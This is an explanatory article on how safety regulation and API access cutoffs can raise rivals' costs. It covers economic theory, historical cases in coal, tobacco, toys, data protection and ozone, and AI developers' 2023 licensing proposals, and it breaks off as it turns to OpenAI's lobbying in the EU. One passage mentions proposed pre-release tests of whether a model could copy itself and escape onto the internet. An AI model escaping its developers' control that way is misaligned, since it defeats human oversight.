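# Regulation and model-access cutoffs as tools of leading AI developers against less cautious rivals

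## How a safety rule or a refusal to supply can raise a rival's costs

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have asked governments to regulate their technology. They have supported official permits for advanced models, mandatory safety tests and legal duties that apply only above a certain size. Some have also stopped selling their models to competitors. The developers describe these steps as safety policy or contract enforcement, while critics describe them as a way to raise costs for rivals that accept more risk. Both descriptions can fit the same act, so the dispute is hard to settle.

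Here, an incumbent is a developer that already has a leading model, high revenue and large computing capacity. A risk-tolerant rival is a competitor that releases or deploys AI under weaker precautions than the incumbents say they apply. The term does not imply that the rival's products do more harm or that the incumbents follow their own precautions.

Most business customers reach an incumbent's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can therefore end the service at any time, and an access cutoff ends it for a particular customer or class of customers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, and run or modify the model independently. An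 API customer could use the answers it buys to build a competing product through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A competing-use clause is a contract term that forbids customers to distill a model or otherwise use it to build a rival one.

Government licensing requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Lawmakers can limit a duty to larger developers by setting a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training (such as 10^26), or a revenue threshold (such as $500 million a year).

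### When higher costs for everyone help one firm

Raising rivals' costs means gaining an advantage by making competitors' production or sales more expensive, without improving one's own product. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until a competitor quits and then tries to recover its losses. The predator loses money immediately, usually more than its smaller victim, in return for profits that may never come. A firm that raises a rival's costs doesn't have to take these early losses. The rival cuts its output as soon as its costs rise, and the large firm can benefit even if the rival never goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm that backs it almost nothing.

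Their model has one dominant firm and many small firms that take the market price as given. Each small firm produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. If a rule raises that cost by c, the small firms offer less at every price and buyers turn toward the dominant firm. Let S be the number of extra units the small firms would supply if the price rose by 1, and D the number of units buyers would give up after the same rise. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by c × S/(S + D). When the small firms can supply any amount at a constant unit cost, S is unlimited and the price rises by the full c.

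The rule usually raises the dominant firm's costs too, but the firm still gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. An increase in the rivals' cost of producing an additional unit raises the price, while the dominant firm pays its own cost increase on everything it sells. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, extended the argument to government rules and found that the same conditions apply whether a private arrangement or a regulation raises the rivals' costs.

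Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, turned the idea into a two-step test for antitrust cases. A court would ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether those higher costs let the firm charge more than a competitive price. Plenty of conduct would pass the first step and fail the second. Raising an input's price from $10 to $10.01 has no meaningful effect. Even a larger increase may not let the firm raise its own price if unaffected competitors or new entrants replace the disadvantaged firms' lost output. The firm has then harmed a competitor but not competition. Krattenmaker and Salop expected few exclusion complaints to survive both steps.

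### A worked example

Suppose several small rivals together sell 50 units of an AI service. Each unit costs them 10 to supply, and competition among them keeps the price at 10. An incumbent sells 100 units of the same service at a lower unit cost. A new safety rule adds 1 to the rivals' unit cost and 0.40 to the incumbent's, perhaps because the incumbent already employs people who do the required testing.

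| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' unit cost | 10 | 11 |
| Market price | 10 | 11 |
| Units the rivals sell | 50 | 30 |
| Units the incumbent sells | 100 | 100 |
| Rise in the incumbent's unit cost | – | 0.40 |

The incumbent receives 1 more for each of its 100 units and pays 0.40 more to supply each one, so its profit rises by 60 even though it has improved nothing. Its profit would have stayed the same if the rule had added exactly 1 to its unit cost, and fallen if the rule had added more.

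Society is worse off by 80, leaving aside any effect on safety. Compliance costs account for 70 of this, with 30 on the rivals' remaining units and 40 on the incumbent's. The other 10 is lost because buyers give up 20 units that they valued at between 10 and 11, on average about 0.50 above the old price. Adding up the buyers' losses gives the same total. They lose 140, made up of an extra 130 paid for the 130 units they still buy and 10 on the units they give up. Of that 140, 60 goes to the incumbent, which leaves a net loss of 80.

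That tally leaves out the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose each of the rivals' original 50 units caused harm h to outsiders, such as fraud victims, who neither bought nor sold the service. The rule removes all of this harm, because 30 units now carry the safeguard and the other 20 are no longer sold. The benefit is 50h, which exceeds the loss of 80 if h is greater than 1.6. On balance, society loses 30 if h is 1 and gains 20 if h is 2.

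The incumbent earns 60 in both cases. It would have the same commercial reason to lobby for the wasteful rule as for the worthwhile one, so its profit doesn't show which one it is backing. Salop and colleagues stressed that a regulation can benefit both consumers and a group of producers, and that ruling out the profit explanation for a rule would not prove that the rule corrects a market failure.

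### What the example assumes

The example assumes for simplicity that the rivals can supply any amount at their unit cost, that the two services are interchangeable, and that the incumbent has no spare capacity beyond 100 units. If the rivals' costs instead rose with output, so that they would add only 20 units for each rise of 1 in the price, S and D would both be 20, the price would rise by 0.50, and the incumbent's gain would shrink from 60 to 10. The price could even fall. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) gives a case in which a cost-raising measure makes small firms so much more responsive to price that the dominant firm cuts its own price from 5 to 4.7.

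The example also treats compliance as a cost per unit. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that much of the theory does the same, but a safety audit or a license application costs roughly the same however much a company sells. An audit that costs 40 adds 0.40 per unit for the incumbent, which sells 100 units, and 4 per unit for a rival that sells 10. Established rivals may not raise their prices in response, because the audit doesn't change the cost of making another sale. The audit reduces competition by making some of them close and discouraging other companies from starting, effects that take longer to appear and are harder to measure.

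Compliance in the example uses real resources, such as engineers' time. If part of the compliance cost were a fee paid to the government, that part would be a transfer, so society's loss would be smaller. Money spent on lobbying would make the loss larger.

The most disputable assumption is that the incumbent's own units do no harm. An incumbent's product may be as dangerous as anyone else's, or more so because more people use it. If each of the 150 original units did harm h and the rule removed all of it, society would gain once h passed about 0.53, a much lower threshold. If the rule exempted the incumbent's product, those 100 units would keep doing the same harm, and the incumbent's profit would rise by 100 instead of 60.

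### Refusing to supply

An access cutoff can also raise a rival's costs, without any government involvement. A company might buy an incumbent's model through the API and use it to build a programming tool that competes with the incumbent's own. If the incumbent then stops supplying the model, the company must switch to the next-best source. The harm to the company depends on how much more that source charges and how much worse its model is.

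With the earlier numbers, suppose a cutoff adds 1 to the rivals' unit cost and nothing to the incumbent's. The incumbent gains 100 from the higher price of its own tool but gives up the profit it made by supplying the model for 50 units. The cutoff is profitable only if that profit was less than 2 per unit. If another developer or an open-weight model offers an equally good substitute at the same price, the rivals' costs don't rise, and the incumbent loses a customer and gains nothing.

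Krattenmaker and Salop used Alcoa to show why substitutes matter. In the early twentieth century, Alcoa was the only US manufacturer of aluminum, which takes a great deal of electricity to make. It reportedly paid power companies to promise not to supply other aluminum makers, in some cases without buying any power itself. The plan could work if good sites for power were scarce, but it would have achieved little if there had been 10,000 utilities that could each serve a large producer.

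A firm with a larger market share also gains more from cutting off a rival. In a hypothetical version of a case about two appliance stores, Krattenmaker and Salop suppose that one store pays manufacturers $650 to cut off the other and can then raise its price by $45. If the store sells 90 units, it collects an extra $4,050 and comes out $3,400 ahead. If it sells 10, it collects an extra $450 and loses $200.

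A supplier can have other reasons to choose its customers. Exclusive arrangements may protect a product's quality after sale or stop competitors from free-riding (benefiting from an investment without paying for it). A developer that uses a competing-use clause against distillation is making a free-riding argument, which doesn't depend on safety. Whether antitrust law forbids a given refusal to deal (its term for declining to supply a competitor) is a separate question.

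### Capture, and Baptists and bootleggers

The older idea of regulatory capture often comes up in the same arguments. It means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. People usually trace the idea to economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase appears nowhere in it. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would seek restrictions rather than cash because new firms would arrive to share a subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out.

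In Stigler's evidence, the largest firms don't always benefit most from regulation. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 percent. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman accepted a less absolute version of Stigler's insight. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he held that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still favor large, established firms, because those firms bear the paperwork and expense more easily.

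Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs overlap but are different. An incumbent that cuts off a competitor's API access may raise that competitor's costs without involving a regulator. A captured regulator may protect a whole industry, including its small firms, at the expense of customers.

The other idea concerns how such rules win support. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the coalition behind laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, and had noticed in earlier government work that industry representatives sometimes feared the repeal of costly rules. The phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" now refers to any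 coalition in which some members support a rule on principle and others because they profit from it.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that readers can learn more from a rule's details than from its stated aim. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. He told readers to look in modern regulation for stricter treatment of newcomers, exemptions for existing producers, and standards that prescribe a technology when they could prescribe a result. By that reasoning, an AI law that requires a specific testing procedure that the incumbent already follows deserves a closer look than one that sets a limit on harm and lets each developer decide how to meet it.

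One developer can play both roles. Its staff may sincerely fear what a careless competitor will release, while its sales department welcomes any burden on that competitor. Yandle's account explains how a rule can attract support from both groups, but it doesn't measure the harm the Baptists fear.

### Motive, effect and justification

Much of the argument over AI companies conflates three questions that need separate evidence: what the firm wanted (motive), what the measure did to costs, prices and competitors (effect), and whether the reduction in harm was worth the cost and whether a cheaper measure would have achieved it (justification).

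An oil case at the FTC around 1980 shows how much a company's motives can differ from the effects of its conduct. The agency's staff suspected that the large oil companies were squeezing independent gasoline sellers, and they asked Scheffman, then a staff economist, for a theory to support the charge. Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, recall that the companies' documents showed great concern about the independents and hinted at plans to shut them out. But sales figures showed that the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them more gasoline. The incriminating documents would have been a poor guide to what happened in the market, and reassuring documents would be no more reliable.

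For any particular law or cutoff, five questions help to keep the evidence sorted.

1. Who pays? If the measure costs rivals more per unit than it costs its backer, and the price can rise, the backer stands to profit. That wouldn't show that it acted for the profit, or that the measure is a bad one.
2. Does the burden follow the danger? A rule that covers equally dangerous products equally, the backer's among them, fits a safety purpose. A mismatch suggests that some other interest shaped the details, though it may only mean that regulators chose a simple rule they could enforce.
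3. What did the backer give up? Lost sales, a delayed release or costs greater than the likely price rise would make its stated concern more credible. A firm can also pay now for protection later, and a good rule may happen to cost its backer nothing.
4. Did a milder measure exist? If a cheaper one would have removed the same harm, safety can't justify the extra burden on rivals. If none existed, the measure might still cost more than the harm it prevents.
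5. Did risky conduct fall? A decline bears directly on the benefit, the 50h of the example, which no company's accounts record. It would not by itself prove that the measure caused the decline, and a drop in the rivals' sales is no substitute for it, since their customers may have taken the same risky use to another supplier.

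## Large firms that backed safety rules in older industries

Critics of AI companies often compare them with companies in older industries. *Against AI regulatory capture* (Erickson, 2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI with the airlines regulated by the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US agency that went 40 years without approving a new major carrier. Comparisons with coal, tobacco, toys, online data and refrigerants are better documented, and not all of them support the critics.

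### Coal wages and the Pennington case

The coal case concerns wages, not safety, but it produced an early version of the theory and the main US legal rule on lobbying against rivals. The US Supreme Court case *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965) began when the trustees of the miners' welfare fund sued a small partnership, Phillips Brothers Coal Company, for about $55,000 in unpaid contributions. Phillips answered that the union and the large mines had conspired to drive companies like it out of business.

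According to Phillips, the union and the large mines both saw overproduction as the industry's main problem and agreed to solve it by eliminating small producers. The union would stop resisting mechanization and help finance it. Wages would rise as machines made miners more productive, and the union would demand the same wages from every mine, mechanized or not. Phillips also said the two sides had jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power producer.

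Oliver Williamson's 1968 article *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* explained why large mines might welcome such a bargain. If a large, mechanized mine uses half an hour of labor per ton of coal and a small mine uses an hour and a half, a raise of $1 an hour costs the large mine $0.50 a ton and the small mine $1.50. The large mine can benefit from the raise even though it also pays it, because its rival's costs rise more. Salop and Scheffman later generalized this mechanism.

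Williamson's analysis shows that the alleged plan made commercial sense. It can't show that anyone agreed to it, and the courts reached different answers on that. The first jury believed Phillips and awarded $90,000, which antitrust law would have tripled. The Supreme Court threw the verdict out because the trial judge had let the jury treat lobbying as part of the illegal plan. The retrial, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966), took about four weeks and produced more than 4,400 pages of testimony. The judge found no conspiracy. He put the low price of coal down to the TVA's own buying policy, and he thought the union's violence in the coalfields was consistent with a plain determination to unionize the area. (He did order the union to pay two other small companies about $312,000 in total under state law for that violence, which included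 dynamite left on one company's equipment.)

Another small producer did prove its case. In *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company* (1970), the Sixth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that the union and Consolidation Coal had conspired to force small Kentucky mines out of business. The award of $2.4 million was tripled to $7.2 million. The allegations closely resembled those in Pennington, but the evidence was different, and the plot alleged in Pennington was not proved.

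### Why lobbying against a rival is usually legal

The Supreme Court's 1965 ruling in the coal dispute still applies today. It followed a 1961 decision, known as Noerr, about railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt trucking companies. Under the two rulings, firms may lobby public officials together without violating the antitrust laws, even if the lobbying is "intended to eliminate competition." Phillips couldn't recover anything for the TVA minimum wage because a public official had set it. A judge could still let a jury hear about the lobbying if it helped explain the purpose of other conduct.

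This protection, usually called Noerr-Pennington immunity, covers requests to government but not private deals. In the same ruling, the US Supreme Court held that a union loses its own antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others. A union could still pursue uniform wages as its own policy, but it couldn't promise the large mines that it would do so.

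There is also an exception for a "sham," which means using a government process itself, rather than its result, to hurt a competitor. A company might file one meritless objection after another to a rival's license application, expecting to lose but knowing that the delay will be expensive for the rival. The US Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993) made the exception hard to use by holding that a lawsuit counts as a sham only if it is objectively baseless, however hostile the motive. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2024) applied similar reasoning to the drug company Merck's dealings with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over its mumps vaccine, writing in a nonbinding appeals court opinion that a selfish aim, even a successful one, doesn't make a petition a sham.

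FTC staff warned in 2006 that reading the antitrust immunity for petitioning the government too broadly can protect abuses of government processes and impose large costs on consumers. Even under a narrow reading, a company can almost certainly ask legally for a safety law that would ruin its competitors, as long as the request is sincere. We therefore can't judge whether the law is a good one from the legality of the request.

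### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, spent years fighting the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco, but in February 2000 it began to seek FDA regulation. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009), a law student's critique of an earlier version of the FDA bill, describes how closely the company worked on the details. Its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that he would try to kill any bill that lacked a certain protection against damages in state lawsuits. The company also criticized two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private, so that it wouldn't appear to be dictating terms to Congress.

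The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, passed in June 2009, gave the FDA broad authority over tobacco products, restricted marketing to young people and required larger warnings. It also let every product on the market by February 15, 2007 stay without the approval that new products would need. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued in *Compromise or Capitulation* that even a law that was perfect for public health would benefit Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led.

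Competitors made the same complaint. According to Investor's Business Daily, Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the US market at the time, and Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, had about 28 percent. A brand with a small share needs advertising and new products to win smokers from Marlboro. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act."

The FDA's handling of new products gives the complaint some support. A company could get a new cigarette approved by showing that it was substantially equivalent to an older one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that the FDA had reached a final decision on 6 of 3,788 such applications. Many of those products could stay on sale while their applications were pending, but products launched after March 2011 could not. The FDA extended its review to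 e-cigarettes in 2016, and by July 2025 it had authorized 39 of them, all from four companies. One of the four was Reynolds, which had fought the 2009 law, and another belonged to Philip Morris's parent company, Altria. Many other sellers ignored the requirement, so the rule was hardest on small companies that obeyed it.

The advertising limits are harder to assess, partly because some never took effect. Reynolds and other companies sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court struck down a ban on color and images in most tobacco advertising. Philip Morris's market share was still about 51 percent in 2015, which is consistent with a frozen market, but it had been close to half before the law too.

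The law's restrictions were poorly matched to the danger of each product. Conventional cigarettes, the deadliest product, stayed on sale, while a less harmful new product had to wait for permission. The law banned strawberry and chocolate flavors but exempted menthol, which was in about 70 percent of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans. It also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring the removal of all their nicotine.

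Public health groups also shaped the law. The Congressional Research Service traced the bill to long negotiations that tried to balance their interests with those of Philip Morris. Some of the groups had held out for more than the company wanted. In an earlier round, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *If Philip Morris is Serious About…* accused the company of a cynical public relations game for refusing to endorse the groups' preferred bill. These groups later accepted a compromise because they didn't think they could win FDA authority without one. Glantz and colleagues doubted that a compromise was necessary, pointing out that Congress had made airline flights smoke-free over the industry's vehement opposition.

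Philip Morris may have valued its reputation as much as its market share. Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* quoted an Altria lawyer who said that backing the bill would establish the company as the most responsible cigarette maker. UCSF (2005) reported that, in the company's own research, 63 percent of the public expected FDA regulation to make people believe that cigarettes can be safe.

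Smoking fell from about 21 percent of US adults in 2009 to about 12 percent in 2022. But it had already been falling for decades, and taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes all contributed, so the decline isn't a reliable measure of how much good the law did.

### Mattel and the 2008 toy safety law

In 2007 Mattel, the largest US toy company, recalled millions of toys. Some had lead paint, and many more contained small magnets that could injure a child who swallowed them. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which passed the House 424 to 1. The law set strict limits on lead in children's products and required testing by an approved outside laboratory. The toy industry's trade association had already asked for mandatory testing.

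The law applied to a woodworker selling toy cars from a garage as well as to Mattel. The Handmade Toy Alliance, which represented small makers and opposed the testing requirement, cited laboratory fees of up to $4,000 for a single toy, though many tests cost far less. A $4,000 test would add $20 to the cost of each toy in a run of 200 and 4 cents in a run of 100,000.

The law also allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that this would protect children at least as well as outside testing. The laboratory had to protect its results from pressure by management and let staff report such pressure to the commission confidentially. In 2009 the commission approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped to bring about the law. Mattel could then do its own testing, while small manufacturers had to pay outside laboratories.

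This is awkward for the law's defenders, but it doesn't prove that Mattel designed the law to hurt small makers. Any company could apply for the same approval, although only a large one would have a laboratory that could qualify. Mattel had also paid for its failures through the recalls and a $2.3 million civil penalty.

A milder measure was possible, and Congress later adopted one. In 2011 it relaxed some of the outside testing requirements for makers that had revenue of no more than $1 million a year and made no more than 7,500 units of the product in question. They still had to meet the lead limits and pay for outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint. The commission reported that toy recalls for lead fell from 19 in 2008 to 4 in 2011. Recall counts also depend on how hard inspectors look, and retailers had tightened their own checks after 2007, but the drop is still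 better evidence of a safety benefit than there is for the tobacco law.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Large firms had not generally sought it, and Google, Facebook and other US technology companies lobbied to weaken it.

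In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began. Within a week, websites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration, measured by the sum of the squared market shares, rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

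In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

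That estimate leaves out any gains in privacy, and some of the apps that disappeared may have misused data. The result also depends heavily on timing, because most apps were available in Europe and so the law affected nearly all of them at once. The websites study reaches a more modest conclusion on firmer evidence.

In both studies, the firms that gained from the rule had opposed it. This matters for the argument about AI because it means a costly law can concentrate an industry without any regulatory capture.

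### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, DuPont opposed most limits for about a decade. In 1986 it began supporting an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, and in March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

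James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) argues that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and DuPont was well placed to sell patented substitutes at higher prices. The evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer had also grown much stronger. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and a major scientific review appeared just days before DuPont's 1988 promise. The timing fits either explanation, and the company may well have acted for both reasons.

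Regulation brought CFC producers a windfall. The US government based each company's production allowance on its 1986 output, which protected existing firms and let them charge more as supply shrank. Congress recovered part of that gain through a tax that began in 1990.

DuPont profited from the Montreal Protocol, but the public badly needed the treaty, and it worked. It covered the dangerous chemicals whoever made them, including DuPont's own product, a business worth about $600 million a year. A UN-backed scientific assessment published in January 2023 found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances under control. It projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

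### How often does this happen?

These cases show that a large firm can gain from a safety rule, often through details such as a cutoff date, permission to test in-house or a quota based on past sales. They can't show how common capture is, because people remember and retell cases for their outcomes. Suppose ten safety rules backed by large firms turned out mainly to protect those firms. The capture rate would be 83 percent if large firms had backed 12 safety rules in total and 5 percent if they had backed 200, but a reader who knew only about the ten couldn't tell which rate was correct.

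The surviving evidence is uneven too. Historians know what Philip Morris's lobbyists told one another because lawsuits forced the company to release its internal files. The coal allegations reached court because small mine operators were still in business to make them. Most firms that lobby never have to release their files, and nobody files a complaint for a company that never started because of a licensing cost. Capture could therefore be more common than the famous cases suggest, though it could also be less common.

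Even with a complete list of rules, researchers would still have to decide which ones were capture. The tobacco law protected the market leader's existing products and also gave the FDA powers that health groups had wanted for years. Whether it counts as capture depends on what else Congress could have passed, and Glantz and colleagues disagreed with the law's supporters about that. To estimate how often such rules amount to capture, researchers would have to choose the rules and define capture before looking at the outcomes. Until someone does that, a history of captured industries gives good reason to read an AI company's proposal closely, but very little basis for predicting whether it would lead to capture.

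## The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request by an AI company for its own regulation when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

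### What Altman and Microsoft proposed

According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the license of a developer that broke the safety rules. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

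Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, though the government would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold, which might cover any model that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. He wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and he warned against rules that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He also said licensing was for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023.

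The other two witnesses were more wary. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. That suited IBM, which sold AI tools to businesses and wasn't racing to build the largest models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported an agency and a safety review like the FDA's, but he warned that the rules could become so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

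Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), nine days later. GeekWire listed licensing for powerful foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) among its main points. The Northlines described a version written for India, in which a developer would meet safety requirements, get a license to deploy the model for permitted uses in a licensed data center, and then monitor the model. Microsoft was one of the world's largest operators of data centers, so the data center requirement would have favored its cloud business. The requirement would also have been hard to reconcile with open-weight models.

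### The case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed argument that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could threaten public safety. They argued that such models can develop unexpected dangerous abilities, are hard to protect against misuse once deployed, and can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release.

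Seven of the 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an employer. Most of the others worked at universities, research institutes or a law firm. The paper carried a disclaimer that an author's name didn't imply an employer's endorsement or the author's agreement with every claim.

In their paper, Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing than Altman had been. They wanted governments to develop safety standards and reporting duties, and thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. They also warned that licenses could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that regulators who relied on industry expertise could drift toward industry's views. Their remedies included subsidies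 for small developers and a waiting period before a former regulator could work for a regulated company.

### How a license would work

No one had written a full set of rules, but Altman's testimony and the paper together suggest how a license might have worked.

1. Before a large training run, a developer would work out whether the planned model was likely to cross the threshold. If so, it might need a development license, which would require it to assess the risks and show that it could protect the model from theft.
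2. During and after training, the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably did what people intended. Outside experts would do tests of their own.
3. The developer would apply to release the model. A model with no apparent severe risk could go out without special restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to keep the trained parameters away from high-risk parties and watch the model closely for perhaps a year. A model with some severe risks would need safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on further training by users. If no safeguard was reliable enough, the developer couldn't release it.
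4. After release, the developer would repeat a shorter assessment, perhaps every three months and before any large update.
5. If the developer broke the rules, or new evidence showed that the model was too dangerous, the agency could restrict or revoke the license.

### Where the burden would fall

Licensing delays would hurt new companies most. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. If a license also took six months, a startup spending $10 million a month on staff and computing would spend $60 million before its first sale. An incumbent might spend as much while it waited, but it could keep selling its previous model.

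The application fee and the audits would probably matter less. If a training run cost $100 million, a $5 million review would add 5 percent, and a company that couldn't afford the review probably couldn't afford the training either. This weakens the argument that licensing would have kept small companies from the frontier, because Altman was right that few could get there anyway. But that reasoning doesn't apply to a company already close to the threshold. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published the week of the hearing by the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, argued that a promising startup would have a reason to stop growing before it reached the threshold.

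An open-weight developer would have a bigger problem, since most of the safeguards in steps 3 to 5 depend on control that it gives up at release. It couldn't check every user's identity, prevent further training or recall the copies. Revoking its license would stop new releases but leave the old one in circulation. An open-weight model with some severe risks and some safe uses might therefore be impossible to release legally, while a similar model behind an API could get a license. That difference is justified if the danger is real, but if officials overestimate the danger, they shut out a competitor without good reason.

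The agency would also have a lot of discretion. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that they had no definition of frontier AI precise enough for a law, and they worried that regulators might keep expanding the list of dangerous capabilities. Americans for Prosperity asked whether officials would license a chatbot from TUSK, a conservative search engine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because the constitutional right to fair procedures depends on that interest. Until the government did so, a startup's investors couldn't be sure what protection the company would have if an official withdrew its permission.

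### The first accusations of capture

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from startups and open-source software. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, made a similar case in a talk that September, using examples of regulatory capture from other industries.

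In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through heavy lobbying. The same month, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models.

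All four had something to lose from licensing. Andreessen's and Gurley's firms invested in startups, and Ng ran a fund that created them. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models. Meta made most of its money from advertising, so giving models away cost it few sales and could weaken competitors that charged for access. Even so, the Llama 2 license forbade customers to use the model to improve a rival language model. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, but his firm had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI, so he also stood to gain if the supposed cartel succeeded.

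Altman had answered part of the charge of regulatory capture before anyone accused him by name, when he asked the Senate to spare small and open-source developers. In a post soon after the hearing, he agreed that regulatory capture was bad and repeated that the rules shouldn't apply to models below the threshold. He had also told senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although the company still had a great deal to gain. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking capture and said that governments needed to discuss the risks early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, offered himself as a counterexample to Ng, having left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger.

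Hinton's reply shows that companies didn't invent the fear. Jason Matheny, head of the nonprofit research organization RAND, had also called for licensing, and he wanted it to stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models. But Yandle's theory allows the Baptists to be sincere, so their existence doesn't rule out self-interest on the companies' part. The accusers offered a plausible motive and effect, but little direct evidence that any company had designed its proposal to hurt competitors. In 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic.

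### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

The most concrete evidence in 2023 of a company's private position concerned the European Union's AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents obtained under freedom of information rules to show that OpenAI had tried to reduce its obligations under the draft law.

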